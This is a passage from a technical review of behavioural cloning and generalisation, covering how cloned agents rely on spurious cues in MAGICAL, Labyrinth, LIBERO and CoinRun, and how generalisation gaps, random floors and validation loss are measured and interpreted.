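| ClusterShape | Group the blocks by shape | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The layout average covers only seven tasks because MoveToCorner has no layout variant. If its block were placed at random, it would be unclear where the demonstrator meant it to go. The clones averaged 0.59 on the other seven tasks in the original arrangement, so that is the fair baseline for the layout average of 0.14. MoveToRegion accounts for almost half of the layout total, and the remaining six tasks average about 0.09. The two clustering tasks are weak evidence because the clones could hardly do them even in the original arrangement.

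The clones' paths are stronger evidence than their low scores that they ignored where the objects were. A clone that headed for the right block but pushed it clumsily would also score badly, but its path would still change with the block's position. These clones' paths often did not. In FixColour, they drove a similar forward arc wherever they started, and in MoveToCorner and FindDupe, they sometimes drove to the side of a block that had shifted slightly.

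All ten recordings of a task share one arrangement, so a block's starting position never varies and a clone cannot lower its training loss by using it. The robot's progress along a familiar route does predict the next action well, so it becomes the spurious cue, even though the task depends on the block's position.

The clones' own recent motion may also have contributed as a cue. They received the current frame and the three before it, about half a second of play, which could give rise to the copycat problem. A clone that continues its own motion would also drive an arc regardless of the blocks. Toyer and colleagues saw a symptom resembling the copycat problem in their first clones, which got stuck in states where the demonstrator's most probable action was to do nothing. The researchers therefore deleted all do-nothing steps from the recordings.

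Two changes to the training made little difference to the layout score. By default, the researchers randomly shifted, rotated, recoloured and added noise to the training images. Without these augmentations, the jitter score fell from 0.56 to 0.37, but the layout score fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. The augmentations therefore taught the clones to tolerate small displacements like those applied in training, which were shifts of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees. A single network trained on all eight tasks scored 0.14 on layout, the same as networks trained on one task each.

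The colour results are harder to interpret because in some tasks colour determines which block the robot should push. The clearest result is from MoveToRegion, where the colour of the only goal region makes no difference to the task. The clones' score still fell from 0.89 to 0.60 when the region changed colour. Colour was also constant across the recordings, so they were consistent with both "drive to the region" and "drive to the region of this colour". In several tasks, agents froze or moved in the wrong direction when an object had an unfamiliar colour.

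MAGICAL is limited as evidence about generated levels because its clones saw only one arrangement of blocks, so they had no opportunity to learn that the blocks can stand elsewhere. Toyer and colleagues describe the test as generalising from a single sample of a hypothetical distribution of variants. If the clones had trained on 200 random arrangements, the blocks' positions would have varied and helped to predict the demonstrator's actions. MAGICAL shows what cloning does with a layout that never changes, so the result carries over to CoinRun's coin but not to the game's platforms and obstacles.

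### What the camera follows

The clones described so far used an agent-centred view, which keeps the robot at the same point in the image, facing the same way, while the workspace appears to move and turn around it. Toyer and colleagues also trained clones with a fixed camera that shows the entire workspace, so the robot moves and the walls stay still. The fixed view contains more information, because the agent-centred image often cuts off part of the workspace, but clones trained with the fixed view scored lower. They averaged 0.04 on layout, compared with 0.14 for the agent-centred clones, and 0.58 on the original arrangement, compared with 0.64.

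MoveToRegion shows how the camera view affects which cues a clone uses. Under the fixed camera, the goal region covers the same pixels in every training frame, and only the robot moves. A clone can therefore predict each recorded action from the robot's position and heading, without using the region. In the agent-centred view, the region moves across the image as the robot turns, and its position helps to predict the next turn. The edges of the workspace also move, so the region is one of several useful features that a clone could use.

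The agents' behaviour fits this account. Agents with the agent-centred view tended to rotate in one direction until the region was centred in the image and then drive forward, a rule that works wherever the region is. Agents with the fixed view often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner when the region had moved.

The fixed-view clones also did worse on the original arrangement of this task, so part of their low layout score might reflect poorer learning overall. A second imitation method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), removes this doubt. In GAIL, the agent practises in the original arrangement while a second network tries to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the agent learns to behave so that the network can't tell them apart.

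| MoveToRegion agents | Original | New colour | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, agent-centred view | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Cloning, fixed view | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| GAIL, agent-centred view | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| GAIL, fixed view | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Both GAIL agents were perfect in the original arrangement, so competence cannot explain why one scored 0.71 and the other 0.08 after the region moved. The fixed-view agent's score hardly fell when the region changed colour, which is also consistent with it driving to a memorised place and ignoring the region. The agent-centred agent did use the region, including its colour, and lost more than half of its score when the colour changed. Robustness to one alteration can therefore be a sign that an agent is not using the relevant object.

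The agent-centred view did not help on every task. In FixColour, the fixed-view clones scored 0.88 on the original arrangement and the agent-centred clones scored 0.62, perhaps because the robot has to compare several regions and only the fixed camera shows all of them at once. On new layouts, the agent-centred clones did slightly better, scoring 0.18 against 0.11.

*Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect on a real robot arm. The researchers cloned policies from 360 demonstrations of picking up a sponge, using either a camera on the arm's hand or a fixed camera beside the table. Both policies succeeded in 85% of attempts under the training conditions. When the researchers changed the table's height, its surface texture or the surrounding objects, the hand-camera policy succeeded in 52% of attempts and the fixed-camera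 policy in 20%. In a simulated version of the task, where the demonstrator could also supply the right action for situations the learner had reached by itself, the hand-camera policy succeeded in 92.2% of attempts under such changes and the fixed-camera policy in 64.4%.

Hsu and colleagues attribute the hand camera's advantage to invariance. If the table, the sponge and the hand all rise by 10 cm, the hand camera's image stays the same, so a policy that relies on it will act as before. The fixed camera's image changes, so a policy that uses it has to learn from data that the change doesn't matter. Invariance cannot fully explain the difference between the policies, because both also received the hand's position as numbers, and two of the three kinds of change did not move anything. The hand camera also fails when it can't see enough of the scene to solve the task. Adding a fixed camera then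 makes learning possible but reduces robustness to new conditions.

CoinRun's image is centred on the player, so a platform two steps ahead looks much the same anywhere in a level. However, the view does not turn with the player, so "right" always means the same action, and the view does not discourage an agent from learning the rule "keep going right".

### Mazes that never repeat

MAGICAL's clones had only one arrangement to learn from, whereas *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) used many. Its program, Labyrinth, generates mazes and stores each one as a graph, with tiles as nodes and the openings between them as edges. The program computes a fingerprint of every graph and rejects duplicates, so no test maze also occurs in training. For mazes of 5×5 tiles, the researchers used 100 each for training, validation and the final test. The agent sees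 the whole maze from above and moves up, down, left or right, and the demonstrator always takes a shortest path.

In the main experiment, every maze has its start in the lower-left corner and its goal in the upper-right corner. Gavenski and Rodrigues call this setting "biased", because it makes "up" and "right" the most common actions in every maze. The reason is geometrical. The agent has to finish four tiles higher and four tiles further right than it began. If its route includes k steps down or left, it needs k extra steps up or right to make up for them, so the share of steps that go up or right is

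(8 + k) / (8 + 2k)

This share is 100% for a route without detours and 83% for a route with k = 2, and it always stays above one half. On a route without detours, a policy that ignores the maze and gives "up" and "right" a probability of one half each has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 per step. A policy that spreads the probability evenly over all four actions has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 per step. A clone can therefore halve its loss on such a route by learning only the bias.

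Gavenski and Rodrigues first trained a clone with a small convolutional network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the recordings). They then trained for longer and also tried a more powerful network, ResNet-18.

| Clone | Training mazes solved | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 1,000 epochs | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| Small network, 10,000 epochs | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 56% | 53% |

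The validation and test mazes were both held out from training, and with 100 mazes in each set, the differences between their results could be due to chance. The gap between training and test results is much larger. The better clones solved every training maze but failed in about half to two thirds of new ones, even though the start and goal were in the same places. Five other imitation methods, each trained for 1,000 epochs, solved at most 5% of the test mazes.

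Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that their clones learn to recognise patterns of walls and the actions that go with them, but not how to navigate. They looked for the training images that the networks represented most similarly to a new image. The closest matches often had similar walls around the agent's position in the new image but showed the agent somewhere else. This is weak evidence by itself, because the walls take up much of the picture and the agent is one small diamond, so almost any way of comparing images would match them by their walls. The ResNet clone also solved 53 of 100 new mazes, so it learned something that carries over, even if that was only local rules about walls combined with a drift towards the upper right.

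Altered mazes provide a better test. The researchers kept the walls and moved either the start alone or both the start and the goal.

| Maze size | Training | Test | Start moved | Start and goal moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 53% | 66% | 56% | 12.5% |
| 4×4 | 34% | 37% | 43% | 6% |
| 5×5 | 37% | 2% | 40% | 0% |

Moving only the start did not lower the clones' success at any maze size. When the goal moved too, success fell sharply, and the other five methods solved none of the 5×5 mazes. These clones apparently did not look for the goal, which is to be expected in the biased setting because the goal is in the same corner in every training and held-out maze.

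On the 4×4 mazes, the clone solved about a third of both the training mazes and the new ones, so there was no generalisation gap. Three other methods also scored between 33% and 37% on all three sets. We would expect these scores if each agent used a shortcut that ignores most of the maze, such as going up and right where possible, and the shortcut happened to work in a third of cases. Running that rule on the same mazes would test this explanation.

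The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of moving the goal, because the researchers never moved the goal alone. The new routes also require many steps down and left, which are rare in the recordings, so a clone that did look for the goal might still have handled these steps badly. In the altered 5×5 mazes, the researchers tested only the clones from the 1,000-epoch runs. It is unknown whether the ResNet clone, which navigated far better, would have gone to a goal in another corner.

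### Benchmarks that a recording can solve

Many popular imitation benchmarks could not have revealed a clone's reliance on such cues, because their test conditions hardly differ from the training conditions. Gavenski and Rodrigues demonstrated this on MountainCar, where a weak car must climb out of a valley. They recorded one sequence of the demonstrator's actions and replayed it in 100 new episodes. The replay averaged −104.87, better than the −110 at which the task counts as solved. The replayed actions don't depend on the car's position, its speed or anything else, so a good score on MountainCar doesn't show which features a clone responds to.

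The replay works because the car always starts in almost the same state. In 100,000 new episodes, the starting state differed from the nearest one in the training data by an average of only 0.0021, summed over position and speed. Replaying a sequence also matched the demonstrator on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the researchers instead found the most similar recorded state at each step and repeated the demonstrator's action from that state. This earned 3,530 points, compared with the demonstrator's 3,536.

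The replay supports Spencer and colleagues' view that many benchmarks are easy, but it also means that the high scores their clones earned on these three tasks and others cannot show that the clones found the real causes of the demonstrator's actions. A low score on such an easy benchmark is still informative.

Procgen's test levels differ from its training levels, but the experimenter doesn't control them. Gavenski and Rodrigues add that, as a result, two random samples of test levels can place different demands on the same clone.

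The MountainCar problem also appears in robotics, on a larger scale. Researchers often use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket, to evaluate vision-language-action models. These are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *RageVLA* (2026), each task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout. The test uses the same tasks and shifts the objects' starting positions by amounts that, according to *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), are too small to see. Leading models succeed in more than 90% of attempts.

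Zhou and colleagues tested three of these models, OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, on scenes with larger changes. When the objects were moved, OpenVLA and π0 failed every attempt at one group of tasks, and π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 never succeeded beyond about 0.4 units. The arm went to the object's old position. When the salad dressing was removed, the arm still reached for the usual spot and closed on empty air, and when a can of soup took the dressing's place, it picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the movement.

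Newer policies have improved, but position is still a weak point. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests seven kinds of change separately and includes examples of policies that fail to locate an object after it has moved. On this benchmark, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 87.8% of all attempts. Its success rate is 94.1% with new backgrounds and 96.2% with new starting positions of the robot, but only 58.4% with new object layouts and 60.9% with new camera angles. Neither benchmark generates its training scenes the way Procgen generates levels, but they show the same cue in much larger networks than those in MAGICAL or Labyrinth.

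### Shortcut, too little data or too weak a network

A clone that fails in changed levels may be relying on a shortcut, but it may also have had too little data, or its network may be too weak or poorly trained. These explanations lead to different predictions, and some experiments distinguish between them better than others.

If a clone fails because of its network or training, improving them should help without any new recordings, as it did in Labyrinth. The first clone solved only 37% of the mazes it had trained on, so it had not even learned the recordings. Longer training and the ResNet raised success in test mazes from 2% to 53% with the same 100 training mazes. The network and its training therefore caused most of the original failure in new mazes, and the 2% success rate is weak evidence about shortcuts.

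In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) repeated three of the MAGICAL tasks with five demonstrations each. They tried to give the clones better visual features by first training the network on 150,000 steps of random driving in the original arrangement. They compared five ways of doing this, including training the network to reconstruct an image, to predict the next one or to work out which action connected two images.

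| Task and training | Original | Jitter | Colour | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchRegions, cloning only | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| MatchRegions, five kinds of pretraining | 0.68–0.72 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.04–0.05 |
| MoveToRegion, cloning only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| MoveToRegion, five kinds of pretraining | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.44–0.52 |

Pretraining almost eliminated the colour problem in MoveToRegion and reduced it in MatchRegions, so weak features at least partly caused it. Pretraining did not improve performance on new layouts in MatchRegions and worsened it in MoveToRegion. Better features do not help if the clone can imitate the recordings without them. Pretraining does not test the effect of network size, but small networks are also an unlikely explanation for the layout failures, since far larger models still reached for the old position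 in LIBERO.

General-purpose pretraining can also favour the wrong features. When Chen and colleagues applied one of their methods to CoinRun, the network responded mainly to the background and much less to the obstacles and the coin. The method trains the network to tell frames apart, and the background's outline is the easiest feature to use because it changes quickly as the player moves. This result is for the pretrained network, not a finished clone.

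"Too little data" can mean too few recordings or too little variety. The MAGICAL results give no sign that more recordings of the same arrangement would help. Chen and colleagues used half as many demonstrations as the original experiment and obtained similar layout scores (0.05 against 0.07 in MatchRegions and 0.64 against 0.48 in MoveToRegion), although the comparison is loose because their training procedure also differed in other ways. Both experiments kept variety fixed, at one arrangement in MAGICAL and 100 mazes for Labyrinth's 5×5 clones, so they don't show how many of the ResNet clone's remaining failures would disappear with 1,000 mazes.

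The best evidence for a shortcut comes from agents that remain competent while their behaviour follows the cue. For example, the fixed-view GAIL agent has a perfect score until the goal region moves, and the robot arm reaches smoothly for a bottle that isn't there. *RageVLA* instead studies a policy that receives the objects' positions as an explicit input. Changing these numbers changes what the policy does even in the original layouts, so it does use them. When the objects themselves move, its success falls far more slowly than that of π0.5, but its training data are also more varied, so the extra input may not explain the whole difference.

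In MAGICAL and LIBERO, a shortcut and a lack of variety are parts of the same explanation, because the unvarying layouts make the shortcut available. More varied object arrangements might fix both. In Labyrinth's biased setting, the two explanations are separate. Training on more mazes could help a clone learn about walls and raise the 53%, but as long as the goal is in the upper-right corner of every maze, the clone doesn't need to learn to look for it.

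## Testing on held-out levels and reading the gap

The better clones in Labyrinth solved every training maze but only 34% to 53% of new ones. The standard test for agents in generated games compares training levels with new levels, and the difference in average score is the generalisation gap. The gap measures how much an agent's success depends on the particular levels it trained on, but not how much it depends on a cue that the generator builds into every level.

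### From seeds to a gap

The experimenter first fixes the training seeds. In Procgen, this means setting the first seed and the number of levels, where zero means no limit. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the usual practice, training on seeds 0 to 199 and testing on an unlimited supply of levels from seed 200 onwards. If the agent is a clone, the demonstrator's recordings must come only from the training levels. Setting aside random frames instead would put near-copies of the training data in the test, because neighbouring frames of an episode are nearly identical.

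Training also involves choices, such as the size of the network and when to stop. The experimenter should make these on a separate group of levels, the validation seeds, because picking the best of many candidates on the test levels inflates the result. Suppose 20 saved versions of a clone would each complete 60% of all possible levels, and the experimenter tries each on 100 test levels. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will appear to complete about 69% if the errors are independent.

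The chosen policy then plays the held-out levels without further training. For a policy that completes about half of them, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 5 points with 100 levels, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. The last step is subtraction. In the notation of Kirk and colleagues,

GenGap(π) = R(π, M_train) − R(π, M_test)

where R is the policy's expected score, averaged over the training seeds in the first term and the test seeds in the second. Both terms have a chance error, so with 100 levels on each side the gap has a standard error of about 7 points. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents mainly by their test score and using the gap as a supplement.

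### How many levels CoinRun takes

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun to measure this gap. They trained each agent for 256 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on either a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels or a new level in every episode. They reported when they released the game that episodes lasted 100 steps on average, so an agent played each level about 25,000 times if it had 100 levels and about 160 times if it had 16,000. They compared a small three-layer network, Nature-CNN, with a deeper one, IMPALA-CNN. They repeated each experiment five times with new training sets and averaged each agent's results over 10,000 episodes.

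| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 84.0% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
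| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Trained on 100 levels, both networks completed almost all of them but only two thirds of new ones. The number of levels needed to close the gap depended on the network. At 4,000 levels, the gap was 1.8 percentage points for IMPALA-CNN and 11.8 for Nature-CNN.

The Nature-CNN results also show why the gap is a poor measure by itself. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 16,000, the gap shrank by 31 points. Success on new levels rose by 21 points, but the other 10 points, about a third of the reduction, came from lower success on the training levels.

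The number of training levels needed also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, a maze game from the same experiments, agents trained on 16,000 levels completed 99% of those levels but only 87% of new ones, and the gap was still about one percentage point with 64,000 training levels. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that about 1,000 levels are enough in MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds, while Procgen's more varied games need over 10,000.

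Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues also tried to improve generalisation from a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels. Generalisation improved when they penalised large weights, switched off random parts of the network, covered patches of the image with random colours or normalised the network's activations. It improved most when they added randomness to the agent's actions during training. The coin was always at the far right, so these results show how well agents cope with new obstacles and platforms but cannot show whether they look for the coin.

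### The Procgen protocol and normalised return

For the 16 Procgen games, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels in the hard setting, or 200 in the easy setting, and testing on the full distribution of levels. They trained agents for 200 million steps on hard levels and suggest 25 million for easy ones. They chose 500 levels because agents begin to generalise at about that number. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels, so memorisation is still a problem at the recommended numbers.

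In another experiment, the researchers made memorisation especially easy. Agents always played the same sequence of levels, advancing after each success, and the episode ended at the first failure. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order at test time, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

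Scores in different games have different scales, so the protocol converts each raw score R into a normalised return:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

For easy CoinRun, R_min is 5, the score of a policy trained without seeing the game screen, and R_max is 10. An agent that collects the coin in 80% of levels has a raw score of 8 and a normalised return of (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. A raw score below 5 gives a negative normalised return.

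R_min cancels when one normalised score is subtracted from another, so normalising does not make the gap easier to interpret. If the normalising range is 5, an agent that scores 9 on training levels and 7 on held-out levels has a normalised gap of 2/5, or 0.4. An agent that scores 6 and 4 has the same gap, even though it does worse on held-out levels than a policy that receives no observations.

### A random agent as the reference

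Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that experimenters should interpret a gap against a reference point they measure under the same conditions. Keshari proposes the random floor, which is the score of an agent that picks uniformly among the 15 actions. Keshari trained agents with PPO on 200 easy levels of eight Procgen games. Each game had six runs of 8 million steps, three with each of two networks. Keshari tested the trained and random agents on the same three seeded draws of levels, with 128 episodes per draw.

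Keshari also compared sampling actions from the policy's probabilities with always taking the most probable action. The table gives scores on held-out levels, except for the last column, which gives the gap when actions are sampled.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action | Gap (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
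| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |

The same Miner networks scored five times the floor when they sampled and about half the floor when they took the most probable action. In CoinRun, agents got the coin in 57% of new levels when they sampled and 36% when they took the most probable action, and the lower rate is not distinguishable from random play. FruitBot agents, however, did better with the most probable action, so no correction factor can convert one kind of score into the other.

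With sampled actions, scores were clearly above the floor in five of the eight games. Results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive after correction for multiple tests, and Heist scores were indistinguishable from random play. Heist still has a gap of 1.54, which a reader who didn't know the floor might mistake for partial generalisation.

One likely reason that always taking the most probable action fails is that the agent gets stuck. If an action leaves the picture unchanged, an agent that sees only the current frame will choose it again, whereas an agent that samples its actions will eventually try something else. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, by Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues, describes a team in a 2020 Procgen competition that had this problem. The team's agent got stuck in one place when it took the most probable action,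 but the team thought that full sampling caused too many early deaths. It therefore sampled with the probabilities sharpened towards the more likely actions, which raised its scores in every game.

Keshari tested another explanation. Several of Procgen's 15 actions have identical effects, so a policy that gives most of its probability to moving left may split it over three actions, leaving some other action as the most probable. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing should fix this, but it did not significantly raise the score in any game, and in CoinRun the score fell from 3.57 to 2.71. The result favours the first explanation but does not prove it, because actions that are equivalent in most states may differ in others.

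These duplicate actions also make it harder to use entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, to judge whether training has finished. Six of the eight games had suspiciously high entropy by cut-offs that Keshari chose. But between 32% and 66% of the entropy was spread over actions with the same effect, and four of the six games were clearly above the floor.

Keshari examined the released code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the agents' actions. In nine of them, the testing code doesn't set this explicitly but inherits it from a default or from the training code. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. Projects therefore often leave the rule for choosing actions to a default, although that choice changed Miner's score tenfold. Each project treats training and held-out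 levels alike, so the audit does not show that any published score is wrong.

Keshari's agents were weak, with an average normalised return of 0.19 on held-out levels. In CoinRun they did clearly worse than the original Procgen agents after the same number of steps. Beating a random policy is also a low standard. The agents' sampled score of 5.72 in CoinRun is well above the random policy's 3.28, but only 0.72 above the 5 points that a policy earns without seeing the game. The gap of 0.02 therefore comes from agents that had learned little that required looking at the screen.

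### What carries over to cloned policies

Keshari's agents learned from rewards, so their scores don't indicate how well clones would do. The floor and the choice of action rule still matter for clones, because clones also assign a probability to every action.

How much it matters whether the clone samples its actions or always takes the most probable one depends on the demonstrator. PPO includes a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, but the cloning loss does not, so a clone of a consistent demonstrator can put nearly all its probability on one action. The two rules then give nearly the same behavior. They can differ a great deal if the demonstrator's timing varies. Suppose a player jumps once during the 20 frames before a chasm, at an unpredictable moment, and the clone learns a jump probability of 0.05 in each frame. Not jumping is the most probable action in every frame, so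 a clone that always takes the most probable action always falls in. With sampling, it jumps at least once in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of its approaches.

A training-level score also means something different for a clone than for a reinforcement learning agent. The agent practises on its training levels and can learn to correct its own mistakes. A clone may fail even on those levels because its small errors compound, which lowers the training score and can make the gap look small. Reporting the demonstrator's score on both sets of levels shows how much success there was to copy and whether the held-out levels are harder.

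### Predicting actions and playing well

An easier test is to measure how well the clone predicts the demonstrator's actions in held-out recordings. The clone doesn't have to play any levels, but the results are an unreliable guide to whether it would succeed in them.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a robot arm dropping a ball into a basket, then compared their prediction errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of the 110 the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrations began with a short idle period. After Cowling removed it from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The held-out demonstrations could not have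 revealed the fault, because the demonstrator eventually moved in every one.

The ranking across all the policies is not quite fair, since Cowling measured their errors over different numbers of future steps. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared directly. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all the difference in success rates came from attempts in which SmolVLA's arm did not start.

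In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) identify two general problems with averaging the error. First, the average ignores consequences. A policy that makes one fatal error of size 1 in 100 steps has a mean squared error of 0.01, which is lower than the 0.0225 of a policy that is always off by a harmless 0.15. Second, the test continues along the demonstrator's path even after an error that would have taken the policy somewhere else. The researchers ranked 12 saved versions of each policy in eight simulated robot tasks. The rank correlation with actual success was 0.52 for the usual validation loss, −0.22 for the squared error of the actions, and 0.83 for a score that tolerates small deviations and discounts everything after a large one.

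In CoinRun, a clone can agree with the demonstrator on 99% of frames and still die because it misjudges a single jump. Keshari found only 9 distinct effects among the game's 15 actions, so a clone can also predict the wrong action without doing any worse in the game.

More capable agents can look worse on this measure. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) compared agents that learned to follow people's instructions in a simulated playroom. Those that also trained by interacting with the room did better at the tasks than pure clones but predicted held-out human actions less well. Clones can instead be selected by how well they play, as in *Distilling Motion Planner Augmented Policies into Visual Control Policies for Robot Manipulation* (2021). After every pass through the data, the clone played five episodes on each of six validation seeds, and the researchers kept the earliest version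 that succeeded in all of them.

### Large gaps and low scores

Success in play is a better measure, but the gap computed from it still needs interpretation. The table compares three results from Keshari's experiments with those of the IMPALA-CNN agents trained on unlimited levels in the original CoinRun experiment. Two of Keshari's results come from longer runs of 25 million steps.

| Agents | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap | Random floor, held-out |
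|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.15 |
| StarPilot, 25 million steps | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| CoinRun, 8 million steps | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.28 |
| CoinRun, unlimited levels | 9.81 | 9.83 | −0.02 | Not measured |

The Heist agents completed 69% of their training levels but only 30% of new ones, about as many as random play. This gap is good evidence that they relied on details of the training levels, but it does not show which details. They could be backgrounds, maze shapes or the positions of keys. The gap also does not rule out reliance on a cue that all levels share. A CoinRun agent could memorise the saws in 200 levels and also go right regardless of the coin, and its gap would reflect only the saws.

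Part of a gap can come from which levels happen to be in each set. The random agent cannot have memorised anything, yet it scored 3.54 on the Heist training levels, 0.39 more than on the held-out levels. That difference could itself be chance, but it is a quarter of the 1.54 gap that Keshari measured after 8 million steps.

The gap can grow even as agents get better at new levels. In StarPilot, the gap was −0.23 after 8 million steps and 2.11 after 25 million, while the held-out score rose from 18.35 to 27.87. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so the extra steps may not explain the whole change.

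When scores are low on both sets, the gap gives almost no information about shortcuts. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero. Agents can also score poorly on both sets because the network is too weak, because training was too short, or because they use a shortcut that works only some of the time, as the clones in Labyrinth's 4×4 mazes may have done. Only a score above the floor shows that an agent has learned something, and what it learned may still be a shortcut.

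### A cue that holds in every level

The CoinRun agents trained on unlimited levels completed 98% of levels in training and 98% of new ones. They can't have succeeded by memorising levels, because they almost never saw one twice. But a policy that ignored the coin, kept going right and avoided the obstacles would have completed the same levels and also had a gap of about zero.

The argument applies to any cue that the generator imposes on all its levels. Suppose a policy relies on such a cue and on nothing specific to the training levels. The training and held-out seeds come from the same distribution p(c), so the policy's expected score is the same on both, and its expected gap is zero however badly it would do without the cue. If R_alt is its score on levels altered to break the cue, the total loss has two parts:

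R_train − R_alt = (R_train − R_held-out) + (R_held-out − R_alt)

The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second is the performance lost to the shortcut, which no test on ordinary levels can measure. Testing on more held-out levels only makes the estimate of the first bracket more precise. The same is true of testing action prediction on held-out recordings.

A few exceptions in the generator would not change the average much. Suppose a version of CoinRun puts the coin on the left in 1% of levels, and a policy that always goes right completes 90% of the others. The policy fails in the exceptional levels of both the training and test sets, so the expected gap is zero and its success rate falls by only about a point. If a clone otherwise follows this policy but has memorised the two exceptional levels among its 200 training levels, its expected gap is about one point, which is also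 the standard error of a test on 1,000 levels. Looking separately at the ten or so test levels with the coin on the left would show that the clone fails in all of them.

That kind of check requires knowing which feature to look at and being able to sort or set levels by it, which is hard when the generator accepts only a seed. Kirk and colleagues note that a small held-out set of seeds tests for little beyond memorisation, even when the agent trains on all the others. If the generator also lets the experimenter set features such as friction and gravity, the test can use combinations that never occurred in training.

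## How cloned agents score on new levels, and what more varied levels change

Mediratta and colleagues tested cloned agents on held-out levels in all 16 Procgen games. Most of the clones scored close to the demonstrator on the 200 levels in the training recordings, but lost about half their normalised score on new levels. Adding recordings from more levels reduced this drop, while adding more recordings of the same levels made little difference.

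### Six methods and one set of recordings

The demonstrators were PPO agents, one per game, trained for 25 million steps on seeds 0 to 199 of the easy setting. Each agent then played those levels until it had produced 1 million transitions, each made up of one frame, the agent's action, the reward and a marker for the end of the episode. The researchers used seeds 200 to 249 to choose training settings and decide when to stop training, and ran the final test on levels from seed 250 onwards, with 100 episodes per agent. Early stopping mattered because many of the methods overfitted within 10 to 20 passes through the data.

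Mediratta and colleagues mention seven methods but list six. Plain cloning predicts the action from the current frame. Three others, BCQ, CQL and IQL, are offline reinforcement learning methods, which use the recorded rewards to estimate the value of each action without playing the game. These estimates tend to be too high for actions missing from the recordings, so BCQ restricts the agent to recorded actions, CQL lowers the estimates, and IQL avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. The last two use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which receives a sequence of recent frames and actions. One does cloning with this extra input. The other, the Decision Transformer, also receives the score still to be earned, which the researchers set high during testing.

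The averages below use Procgen's normalised scores and weight all 16 games equally. The CoinRun columns give raw scores out of 10.

| Method | All games, training levels | All games, new levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.51 | 0.24 | 9.48 | 8.26 |
| Transformer clone | 0.42 | 0.09 | 9.32 | 7.66 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.44 | 0.10 | 9.42 | 8.08 |
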